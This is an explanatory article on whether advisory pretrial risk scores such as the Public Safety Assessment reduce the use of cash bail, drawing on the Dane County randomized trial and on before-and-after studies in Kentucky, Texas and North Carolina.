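# Do Advisory Risk Scores Reduce the Use of the Options They Advise Against?

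## What an advisory score can change, and how to measure it

An advisory risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case and leaves the decision to whoever receives it. Courts use such scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Hospital software attaches comparable warnings to drug orders, web browsers show them before opening suspect sites, and researchers have begun to give AI agents (language models that act through software tools) predictions about the risk of their own next step. In each setting, the advice often discourages one option, but the decision-maker can still choose it. The most obvious measure, how often decisions match the advice, does not show how much less often people choose that option because of the advice.

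On May 25, 2018, after 11 days in jail, Eddie Armstrong appeared before Brian Asmus, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin. Armstrong had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a fight in which he allegedly punched his fiancée, and he had missed a court date, according to Hamer (2019), who covered the case for the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism. Asmus could order a signature bond, which would release Armstrong on a signed promise to return with no payment beforehand, or set cash bail, which would keep him in jail until someone deposited the money. The longer version of the story, Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, reports that the prosecution asked for $300 and that Armstrong's lawyer doubted his client could have paid. Asmus also had the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial score, and its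 recommendation of a signature bond with no conditions. He called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the recommendation as non-binding and reports that hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes, with some 20 to 40 people in an afternoon.

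### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA using records of roughly 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which trains courts to use the tool. The PSA uses nine facts about age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

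Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full scoring rules, which are simple enough to apply on paper. For the risk of missing court, a charge already pending at the time of arrest adds 1 point, and any prior conviction adds 1. One missed court date in the past two years adds 2, two or more add 4, and a missed date more than two years ago adds 1. A table converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. A total of 0 becomes a 1, a total of 3 or 4 becomes a 4, and only a total of 7 becomes a 6.

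Armstrong's reported scores were 4 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, with no violence flag. These scores match his reported history if his missed court date was recent, at least one of his other cases was already pending, and he had no prior convictions. On the missing-court scale, the pending charge adds 1 point and the missed date adds 2, and a total of 3 points gives a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, they add 3 and 1, and a total of 4 points gives a score of 3. The violence flag requires 4 points, and he would have had 3 if the assessor classed the fight as a violent offense. In that case, one old misdemeanor conviction would have triggered the flag and raised his new-arrest score to 4 without changing his missing-court score.

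The recommendation comes from a local rule that maps PSA scores to actions, though news reports tend to attribute it to the PSA itself. Dane County called its rule the Decision Making Framework. These rules differ a good deal. A framework that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) wrote for Arizona courts added the two six-point scores together and advised release without conditions for totals from 2 to 5 and release with conditions for totals from 6 to 8. Armstrong's total was 7, so he would have received a stricter recommendation there. The City of New Orleans used a grid with five risk levels and moved a defendant up one level if the violence flag was on. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) tells courts to report the three results separately and never to combine them into one score, so whoever writes the local rule decides how to weigh them against each other.

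The local rule also determines whether the advice can include cash bail. The sample rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leave out both detention and money that a person must pay before release. Dane County's rule included cash bail and advised it in about 36 percent of the cases that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. A score of this kind discourages cash bail for some people and encourages it for others, which strongly affects how the total use of cash bail changes.

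A judge can also use the score while largely ignoring the recommendation. Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge who consulted the printouts at later bail reviews, told Greiner and colleagues that he looked at the two six-point scores and the events they were based on, and paid little attention to the recommended action.

### Available, automatic, or presumed against

People speak of "following the score" under three arrangements that put quite different pressure on a decision-maker.

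In Armstrong's hearing, cash bail was one of two available bonds, and neither was the default. Asmus had to choose one, and neither choice took more work than the other.

Supervision after release worked differently in the same courtroom. If the commissioner's order named no level of supervision, the county's pretrial office applied the level recommended on the printout. Officials involved told Greiner and colleagues that commissioners rarely if ever named one, so the recommendation usually took effect by default. A default can also be the option that a score advises against. Before the hearing, people arrested for a misdemeanor stayed in jail unless they paid an amount set by a statewide schedule, and people arrested for a felony had to wait there for the commissioner. Jail was therefore the default before the hearing, whatever a score might later advise.

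The remaining arrangement is the presumptive default, in which a rule sets one outcome and the decision-maker may depart from it, usually with a stated reason. Kentucky adopted such a rule for money bail in 2011. This is not the usual pattern, as Garrett and Monahan observe in *Judging Risk* that states have made risk instruments advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. The terms can be confusing, because the guide to the release matrix calls the levels in its grid "presumptive" and urges courts to make few exceptions. But a label alone puts no burden on a judge who ignores it, whereas a duty to give reasons takes a little time and leaves a record that a colleague or a reporter can read.

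If cash bail falls after a court adopts a presumptive default, the score may have informed the judges, or the judges may have wanted to avoid writing the explanation required to depart from the default. If a court changes what happens automatically, cash bail may fall without anyone looking at the score. A study can isolate the effect of the advice only by comparing decisions made with and without the score when judges are free to set cash bail in both cases.

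### In what sense cash bail is harmful

Cash bail and jail before trial are separate outcomes, since some people pay and go home, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail on another hold, for instance from immigration authorities. In Wisconsin, however, the two were closely linked. The state had no commercial bail bond industry, and its legal procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone attempting it. A commissioner who wanted something other than near-automatic release set cash bail, knowing that a high amount might keep the person in jail until the case ended.

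The harm of that jail time is well documented. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared arrested people who differed in little except whether they came, more or less by chance, before a stricter or more lenient bail judge. They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty, and that it reduced later employment in the formal economy.

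The best argument for detention comes from the same study, which found that it reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, although it had no net effect on crime once the later period was counted too. Judges are keenly aware of the risk of releasing someone. McNamara told Hamer that in 2009, as a new judge, he released a man who was too poor to pay bail, and eight hours later the man stabbed his brother. Even lawmakers who wanted less cash bail did not regard all detention as a mistake. A Wisconsin legislative committee that drafted limits on cash bail also drafted a power to detain potentially dangerous defendants outright.

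Research support for money bail itself is weaker. In its matrix guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that sound studies do not show better court attendance or public safety when people must pay before release. The organization encourages courts to drop such payments, so its summary deserves some caution, but the evidence from Dane County is consistent with it. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) estimate, as part of a best guess about that one county, that bail decisions there could deter only about 5 percent of arrested people from missing court or offending again.

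Whether an option should be called "harmful" therefore depends on whether the risk justifies it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a consensus that courts should avoid jail before trial unless the risks of release are high enough. Cash bail harms people who cannot pay it, but people disagree about how often the risk justifies its use, so a fall in its use is not necessarily an improvement.

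### Agreement and effect

Asmus agreed with the recommendation in Armstrong's case, and his words suggest that it was decisive, but he might have ordered a signature bond anyway because he had heard a defense lawyer ask for one. Ben-Michael and colleagues write D(1) for the decision that the commissioner would make with the recommendation and D(0) for the decision he would make without it, where each equals 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. The effect of the recommendation in one case is D(1) − D(0), but nobody can observe both decisions in the same case. The agreement rate uses only the decisions actually made and measures how often they matched the recommendations.

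An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a score covers 1,000 cases and advises against an option in 700 and for it in 300. Without the advice, decision-makers would use the option in 200 of the 700 and 150 of the 300. With the advice, they decide against the option in 15 percent of those 200 cases, and they use it in 20 percent of the 150 cases where the score favours it but they would not otherwise have used it.

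| Invented example | Cases | Option used without advice | Decisions that move | Option used with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against the option | 700 | 200 | 30 away from it | 170 |
| Advice for the option | 300 | 150 | 30 towards it | 180 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 350 | 60 | 350 |

Before the advice, decisions already matched the recommendation in 650 cases: 500 in which the option would have been discouraged and nobody used it, and 150 in which it would have been encouraged and somebody did. Afterwards they match in 710. Agreement rises from 65 to 71 percent, every decision that moved went the way the score advised, and the option is exactly as common as before. An evaluator who saw only the 71 percent might conclude that the score governs most decisions, when it changed 6 percent of them. (Someone who never used the option at all, and never looked at a score, would agree with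 it 70 percent of the time.)

In general terms, let *a* be the number of cases in which the advice is against the option and the decision-maker would have used it anyway, and let *b* be the number in which the advice is for the option and the decision-maker would not have used it. If the advice moves a share *p* of the first group and a share *q* of the second, then

change in use = *qb* − *pa*

change in agreement = *qb* + *pa*

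Use falls only when *pa* exceeds *qb*, so the local rule matters as much as people's willingness to follow it. If everyone in the invented example followed every recommendation, agreement would reach 100 percent, but use would fall only from 350 to 300, because the rule recommends the option 300 times. If they followed only the recommendations against the option, use would fall to 150.

The formula assumes that nobody moves against the advice, but some people might. A commissioner who distrusts the tool could set cash bail partly because the tool advises against it. Suppose the advice persuaded 40 of the 200 to drop the option and provoked 10 others into using it. The table would still show a net 30 fewer uses in that row, but the true share persuaded would be 20 percent instead of 15. The totals would remain correct, but *p* and *q* would be only the minimum shares of people persuaded.

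To estimate these effects, a researcher needs the recommendation in every case, including those in which the decision-maker never sees it, and a stand-in for the decisions that would have been made without it. Decisions from before the score was introduced are often a poor stand-in. Ten months before Dane County introduced the PSA, for example, it adopted a rule that brought people to their first hearing sooner. According to a judge's letter cited by Greiner and colleagues, the median wait was 47.7 hours under the new rule and 64.5 under the old. In a comparison of jail time before and after the score, some of that difference would have looked like an effect of the score. Withholding the recommendation at random avoids this problem, provided that what a commissioner learns from the printouts does not affect decisions in the cases without one. Dane County withheld it at random, and the early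 data resembled the invented example: agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points while cash bail stayed at about a quarter of cases.

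## A randomized trial of a risk score in a bail court

In Dane County, the last digit of the case number determined whether the commissioner saw the PSA. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Court employees called assessors printed the results and brought them to the hearing if the number was even, but their software blocked the printout if it was odd. The court clerk usually read the number aloud, so anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. Greiner and colleagues believe that the rule failed in at most a few cases.

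The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers then followed each case for two years. Most of them worked at the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. Imai and colleagues call the trial the first real-world randomized test of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions in criminal justice, although researchers had tested bail guidelines in Philadelphia decades earlier. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, helped pay for the research, but this is less of a concern because the results were not favorable to the PSA.

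Assigning hearings by case number produced similar groups. The first year had 2,262 hearings, half with the printout and half without. The average score for the risk of missing court was 2.96 in one group and 2.90 in the other, and the violence flag was on in 18.4 and 18.5 percent of cases.

The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history they were based on. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also received copies, usually minutes before the hearings began. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to refer to the printout in their arguments or explain why they disagreed with it, and if nobody else mentioned it, the assessor frequently did. The advice was therefore presented fairly forcefully, though the commissioner could ignore it. In the odd-numbered cases, he had no printout but still had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, could search state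 court records, and heard from both lawyers. The trial therefore measures what the printout added to an ordinary hearing.

In both groups, the commissioner chose the type and amount of the bond and could add conditions such as drug tests or GPS monitoring. Wisconsin law limited cash bail to the amount needed to bring the person back to court. A signature bond also included a sum that the county could claim if the person broke the terms, but the county rarely tried to claim it.

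The PSA's makers hoped that judges would release more low-risk people and fewer high-risk people, according to *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in The Practice, a Harvard Law School magazine. They did not design the tool simply to reduce cash bail.

### More cash bail for some, less for others

Ben-Michael and colleagues published the counts needed to check this for the first year. They kept only each person's first case in the study, which left 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. The percentages, differences and intervals below are calculated from their counts.

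| Recommendation | Cash bail without printout | Cash bail with printout | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 (−7.2 to 0.4) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 (0.8 to 15.8) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |

The first row is the closest the trial comes to testing whether advice against an option reduces its use. When the recommendation was against cash bail, the commissioner used it about a quarter less often with the printout than without it. But the interval is wide, running from a slight increase to a fall of almost half, so this row alone doesn't rule out that the advice had no effect.

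The second row gives firmer evidence of an effect, in the opposite direction from the first. The two effects differ by 11.8 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 20.2, which makes it hard to argue that the commissioner ignored the printout.

The number in the second row is larger because the commissioner rarely set cash bail against the recommendation even without the printout, so there were few such decisions to change. In 1,000 cases with the same mix of recommendations, he would have set cash bail against the advice in about 95 without seeing it, and the printout changed about 22 of these, or 23 percent. He would have ordered a signature bond in about 204 cases where the advice was cash bail, and the printout changed about 30 of these, or 15 percent. The larger number therefore does not show that he found harsh advice more persuasive. If anything, the advice against cash bail changed a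 larger share of the decisions it could have changed.

The larger set of 2,262 hearings, which includes repeat arrests, shows the same pattern. Greiner and colleagues found more signature bonds with the printout for people who scored 2 or 3 for risk of a new arrest, and fewer for people who scored 4, 5 or 6. Across all scores, 68.9 percent of people received a signature bond with the printout and 71.1 percent without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is not evidence of a general move away from cash bail.

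It is less clear which parts of the printout influenced the commissioner. Jason Hanson, who conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, told the researchers that he started with the score for missing court and any recent missed dates. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid less attention to the recommendation, because he doubted that much evidence supported the local rule, and little to the violence flag. Yet when the flag was on, signature bonds were noticeably less common in cases with the printout. Greiner and colleagues suggest that a long criminal history, set out clearly on one sheet, may have mattered more than the flag itself. The table sorts cases by recommendation, but it shows the effects of the whole printout, and the recommendation alone might have had a smaller effect.

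Imai and colleagues also reported two more tentative findings from the first year. The printout may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Calculations from their counts show that cash bail for women fell from 20.9 to 16.2 percent, but the data included only 400 women, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 3.

Greiner and colleagues also reported that the printout roughly halved the variance of bail amounts, and they called the result strong. I would not rely on it, for a simple arithmetic reason.

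The test behind the claim assumes that the amounts follow a bell curve, but most were zero and the largest was $1,000,000. A single order of that size would account for about half of the difference in variance between the groups.

### Final results

Griffin and colleagues reported on the full 30 months in January 2024. The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Their worked example concerns people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest:

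| New-arrest score of 5 | With printout | Without printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

The printout led the commissioner to treat this group more harshly, mostly by setting small amounts of cash bail instead of signature bonds. Griffin and colleagues' summary has no matching figures for people with low scores, so the first-year counts remain the most useful evidence on advice against cash bail.

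The changed decisions had no visible effect on later outcomes. New arrests followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference in new violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness. In December 2019, before any results were available, Greiner asked Hanson what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed dates, new crime or jail time. "I'd be astonished," Hanson replied. He liked the tool and believed it improved his decisions.

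Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison leaves out high scorers who were never released. If the commissioner tended to keep the riskiest of them in jail, the score would look less informative than it was. Closer supervision of high scorers could have the same effect.

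The other explanation, based on the earlier 5 percent estimate, is that bail made little difference to behavior. If so, even a perfect score could have had little effect. Suppose the printout changed 6 percent of decisions and 5 percent of the people affected responded. About 3 people in 1,000 would then behave differently, some for the better and some for the worse, and a trial of this size could not detect that. If this explanation is right, the unchanged arrest rate is very weak evidence about whether the PSA is a good predictor.

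The lack of a significant difference in days in jail is more surprising, because cash bail can directly keep people in jail. But some people could pay $500 or less, others received signature bonds because of the printout, and a judge could revise the bail later. The estimate is also imprecise. In the first-year data, the interval for jail time ran from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more, which includes reductions that any county would care about. Griffin and colleagues conclude from the full data that the printout "simply had no effect" on outcomes, but the absence of statistically significant differences does not by itself establish that.

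The groups also differed in supervision. In even-numbered cases, the pretrial office normally used the recommended level of supervision, and in odd-numbered cases it used its own judgment. The comparison of arrests and missed court dates therefore combines the effects of bail decisions and supervision. The comparison of bail decisions is not affected, because supervision came afterwards.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

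A printout could leave total cash bail unchanged and still improve decisions if it led the court to shift cash bail towards people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. Testing this requires knowing what each person would have done on a signature bond. The records show this for people who received one, but nobody can know it for people who received cash bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

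Ben-Michael and colleagues treat each decision as a guess about how the person would behave on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers can count the false negatives directly but cannot count the false positives in either group.

Randomization solves part of the problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the commissioner gives signature bonds to more of these people when he sees the printout, he must set cash bail for that many fewer of them. We can therefore calculate how much the printout changes the number of false positives without knowing the number itself.

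In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 211 of 943 people (22.4 percent) received a signature bond and then committed a new crime when there was no printout. With the printout, 202 of 948 (21.3 percent) did, so false negatives fell by 1.1 points. The share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the characteristics of each case, also found no significant improvement for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates.

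The researchers could also assess an untested system in which the recommendation takes effect without a commissioner. It would have made the same decision wherever the commissioner and the recommendation agreed, so only the disagreements matter. In 195 of the cases he decided without the printout, he ordered a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and the outcomes are on record. In another 89, he set cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. The researchers can still calculate the best and worst possible outcomes for the unknown cases, and so put bounds on how well the score alone could have done.

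The simplest example is violent crime, again calculated from the published counts. In the group without the printout, 36 people on signature bonds later committed a new violent crime. Even if all 36 were among the 195, which is the assumption that favors the score, the score alone would have imposed cash bail on the other 159, who committed no new violent crime. It could have spared at most 89 people an unnecessary cash bail. The score would therefore have produced at least 70 more false positives than the commissioner did, a difference equal to 7.4 percent of all cases, before allowing for sampling error.

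The score alone did worse mainly because the local rule recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner set it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear reduction in false negatives to offset the extra false positives. The commissioner also knew things the score left out, such as the details of the incident and sometimes the person's job and family ties. But the PSA's scores do not set the threshold for cash bail, and a more lenient local rule using the same scores would have produced fewer false positives and probably more false negatives.

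How much worse the score alone was depends on how bad each type of error is. For violent crime, the analysis favors the commissioner if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one false negative. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these values, the data do not show which was better, and the researchers could not prefer the score alone at any weighting between 0.01 and 100. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between the two bonds. It was also harsher than the commissioner and produced more false positives.

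This way of marking decisions has a serious limitation, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would also have offended on cash bail. If cash bail changes the behavior of only 5 percent of people, most of these "correct" decisions prevented no offense. The method measures how well someone predicts offending, which is only part of making good bail decisions.

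Ben-Michael and colleagues published the analysis in the peer-reviewed *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In the October 2024 version, they still used the first year's data and described the results as an illustration of the method, so the comparison with the score alone is less settled than the final results on arrests and jail time.

### One commissioner, one county

The intervals in this section reflect uncertainty about cases but not about judges, because one commissioner, Hanson, made most of the decisions. He liked the PSA, had taken part in planning meetings for the study, and knew that researchers were watching. A commissioner who resented the tool might have ignored it or reacted against it, and we could not learn how often that happens by studying another 2,000 of Hanson's hearings.

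Because the same person decided cases with and without the printout, differences between judges cannot explain the results. But Hanson said that as he grew used to the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the odd-numbered cases. He could not be sure of his guesses, because the assessors searched more records than he did. To the extent that he guessed correctly and acted on his guesses, the score influenced the odd-numbered cases too, and the trial understates its effect.

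Imai and colleagues kept only each person's first case, so no decision they analyzed could reflect Hanson's memory of an earlier printout about the same person. He could still have learned the general pattern from other people's printouts. They looked for signs that printouts in earlier cases affected later decisions, and their evidence was consistent with no such influence. A gradual change in how Hanson handled every case would be harder to find, because it would affect both groups alike.

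Dane County was already trying to keep fewer people in jail, and 72 percent of people arrested there between 2012 and 2016 received only signature bonds. In cases where the advice was against cash bail, the commissioner decided against it about 85 percent of the time without seeing the advice. The same advice could change far more decisions in a court that routinely sets cash bail for low-risk people, but we cannot tell from Dane County whether judges in such a court would accept it.

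The Access to Justice Lab has run three more trials in another state, where it assigned the printout by person instead of by hearing. Each person therefore stays in the same group even if the police arrest them again, but a judge can still learn to guess the scores. In January 2024, Griffin and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations held elsewhere, and promised Dane County a report on the combined results.

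## Courts before and after they introduced risk scores

Kentucky's judges set money bail far more often than Dane County's commissioner did, so advice against it could change many more decisions. In the spring of 2011, judges granted release without money bail to only 32 percent of people at their first bail decision. That June, a state law, House Bill 463, made such release the presumptive default for most people arrested.

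According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky had used some form of pretrial score since 1976, but judges did not have to consider it until House Bill 463 required them to in 2011. The bill also created a presumption that covered everyone with a low or moderate score.

According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking, described the person and the alleged offense, and gave the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes. To override the presumption, the judge had to give a reason, but a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough.

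The scoring tool ran from 0 to 24 points. About 90 percent of cases scored below 14, which counted as low or moderate risk. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched how often judges already avoided money bail, so legislators were asking for far more leniency as well as better sorting of cases. Unlike Dane County's rule, the law made no recommendation for high scores, so it never advised money bail.

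### Less money bail, but nearly as many people in jail

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson compared outcomes before and after the law took effect, using about 1.03 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016.

The best-known result concerns jail. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal policy group, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk people released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent after the reform. It would have reached 100 percent if judges had always followed the presumption of release. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

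The law had a larger effect on how often judges used money bail than these figures show, because the figures count everyone who left jail, including people who paid to get out. The Intercept (2020) reports from Stevenson's study that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges, in Stevenson's words, "were going back to their prior ways."

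Rough arithmetic helps explain the gap between 13 points and 4. Albright, using a narrower set of cases, finds that about 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk people were released without money bail before the law, and that the law added about 15. If 63 of the 100 left jail in total, then about 32 of the other 69 must have posted bail. If the 15 had been typical of those 69, about 8 of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, so the release rate would have risen by 8 points instead of 4. Judges may have dropped money bail mainly for people who could have paid it, or people who still faced money bail may have found it harder to pay.

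The release rate also depends on whom the police bring to jail. House Bill 463 required officers to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. If that kept the people who were easiest to release out of jail, the release rate would have fallen even if no judge had become stricter.

### Separating the rule from the score

House Bill 463 made the score compulsory and created the presumption on the same day, so a simple comparison of bail decisions before and after that day cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

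Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when Kentucky's method of calculating the score did not change. The data exclude offenses for which the law replaced arrest with a citation. The law made no recommendation about people with high scores, so they serve as the comparison group. Their bail decisions hardly changed. Relative to them, the share of people with low and moderate scores who were released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points.

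This comparison accounts for anything that affected all defendants equally, such as a general mood of reform, but not for any other provision of the law that applied only to people with lower scores. The result still fits Stevenson's, since a rise of 15 points among 90 percent of cases is a rise of 13.5 points overall, close to the 13 she found.

Judges might still have changed their decisions because they were hearing the score for the first time. To check this, Albright looks at people just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 have nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation of release without money bail. Three things could produce a gap between them:

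- *R*, the effect of the recommendation
- *L*, the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"
- *F*, the effect of prior felony convictions, which are noticeably more common just above the line

After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, so *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7. Before the law there was no recommendation, and judges heard the risk level in only some share *s* of cases. The gap then was 6.5 points, so *sL* + *F* = 6.5. Subtracting one from the other gives

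*R* + (1 − *s*)*L* = 6.2

We can estimate *s* at the line between low and moderate risk, because people on both sides received the same recommendation and only the label differed. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases before the law. The label effect *L* is therefore at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points, so *R* is between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

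That range is less certain than it looks, because it leaves out sampling error and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. It also assumes that judges had used the risk level equally often near both lines. Still, it is plausible that most of the change came from the rule, since most judges already had the score.

Albright describes the effect at the line as a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions. This is correct, but few people there received lenient decisions to begin with, so a small change in percentage points is a large percentage increase. The same effect is a 5 to 7 percent reduction in money bail. The table shows Albright's other estimates converted in the same way. "Money bail" here includes a few outright refusals of release.

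| Group | Money bail without the rule | Fall in points | Share of money bail orders avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor charge, 0 points | 34% | 15 | 43% |
| Any charge, 0 points | 40% | 15 | 37% |
| All low and moderate scores | 69% | 15 | 22% |
| Any charge, 13 points | 82% | 10 | 12% |
| At the line, recommendation alone | 84% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 5 to 7% |

The rule worked best for people with no criminal record. Judges mostly kept setting money bail for people just below the cutoff, even though the law treated both groups the same.

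Kentucky's 22 percent reduction for the whole group is close to Dane County's 23 percent, but the Dane County estimate is so imprecise that the match may be luck. In Dane County, the reduction amounted to about 3 fewer cash bail orders per 100 people whom the score advised releasing. In Kentucky, it amounted to 15 fewer because judges there had been setting money bail much more often.

### Why a recommendation would matter to someone who already has the score

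People charged with misdemeanors who have no risk points have no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. They are obviously low risk, so a judge learns nothing from a "low" rating. Yet the use of money bail for this group fell by 15 percentage points, which is hard to explain if a recommendation works only by informing judges.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes who gets the blame. In a simplified model, a judge sets money bail when

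chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

A judge who releases someone against expectations takes the full blame if that person commits a crime. Following the legislature's recommendation reduces that blame because the judge can point to the rule. Fewer cases therefore pass the threshold for money bail, even though the judge's view of the risk is the same as before. Stevenson and Doleac had also suggested that scores might give judges "political cover" for lenient decisions.

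The Kentucky data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Some judges may have followed House Bill 463 because it was the law. Others may have wanted to avoid giving even a short reason over the phone. Albright's method separates the recommendation from the prediction, but it cannot separate these motives. The recommendation it measures was also a presumptive default that judges had to explain departing from, so its effect may be larger than that of a purely advisory printout.

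Related evidence comes from settings without such a presumption. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases where officials made arithmetic mistakes when calculating advisory sentencing guidelines. Sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations, even though a calculation error carries no information about the defendant. Albright also cites Hausman (2024) on the US immigration agency ICE, whose release rate halved after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. That case is less clear because ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

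Earlier presentations of the same research reported that judges overrode Kentucky's presumption more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The main text of the 2025 version does not include this comparison, so the finding deserves more caution than the results above. Individual judges may have treated Black and white defendants differently, or stricter judges may have worked in places where more of the defendants were Black. The second explanation is possible because judges varied widely. Stevenson and Doleac found that some released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk people without money bail, while others almost never did. In either case, defendants with the same score could have different chances of release without money bail.

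### A Texas county that changed overnight

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk score on a single day. This let them use a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in outcomes at a cutoff, in this case the start date. People booked the day before should closely resemble people booked the day after, except that only the second group had scores. The researchers can therefore treat the gap at that date between the earlier and later trends as the effect of the policy.

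The method requires that nothing else changed that night, which is much easier to defend than the assumption needed to compare whole years.

Nonfinancial bonds rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, both in relative terms. If the county had been detaining 40 percent of people, for example, the rate would have fallen to 36.6 percent. Kentucky's rise of 15 points was about 50 percent in relative terms, so the Texas effect was many times smaller.

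Neither effect lasted more than two months. The fading is harder to establish than the jump, because the comparison gets weaker as more time passes and other things change. An effect this small could also become undetectable without disappearing completely.

In a 2018 version of the study, Sloan and colleagues wrote that poor defendants appeared to account for the results. That would explain why detention fell along with financial bonds, since a person without savings may be able to go home only if the bond is nonfinancial, while a person with savings can go home under either kind. The policy did not increase violent crime before trial, although there were some signs of an increase in nonviolent crime.

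### Reforms that took effect before the score

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 along with other changes to its bail policies. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organization MDRC, compared what followed with an estimate of what would have happened without these changes. It found that the county used less financial bail and detained a smaller share of defendants. More people were released on a written promise or an unsecured bond, which requires payment only if they break its terms. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas and convictions, perhaps because fewer people were pleading guilty to get out of jail. MDRC found no evidence of more missed court dates or new charges, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges after the reform.

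Most of the changes in release conditions, which a county official could easily present as a success for the PSA, occurred at a step before anyone had completed the PSA report. MDRC concludes that the information in the report could have had at most a small effect on how judges set those conditions.

The county had also used a different risk assessment before 2014, so even a perfect estimate of the PSA's effect would compare a new score with an old one. Mecklenburg County provides better evidence that a court can reduce financial bail without obvious harm to public safety than it does about the effect of advice. MDRC found no racial disparity in how the county set release conditions and no effect of the PSA on racial disparities, although the PSA rated Black defendants as high risk more often than others.

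### Virginia's score for sentencing

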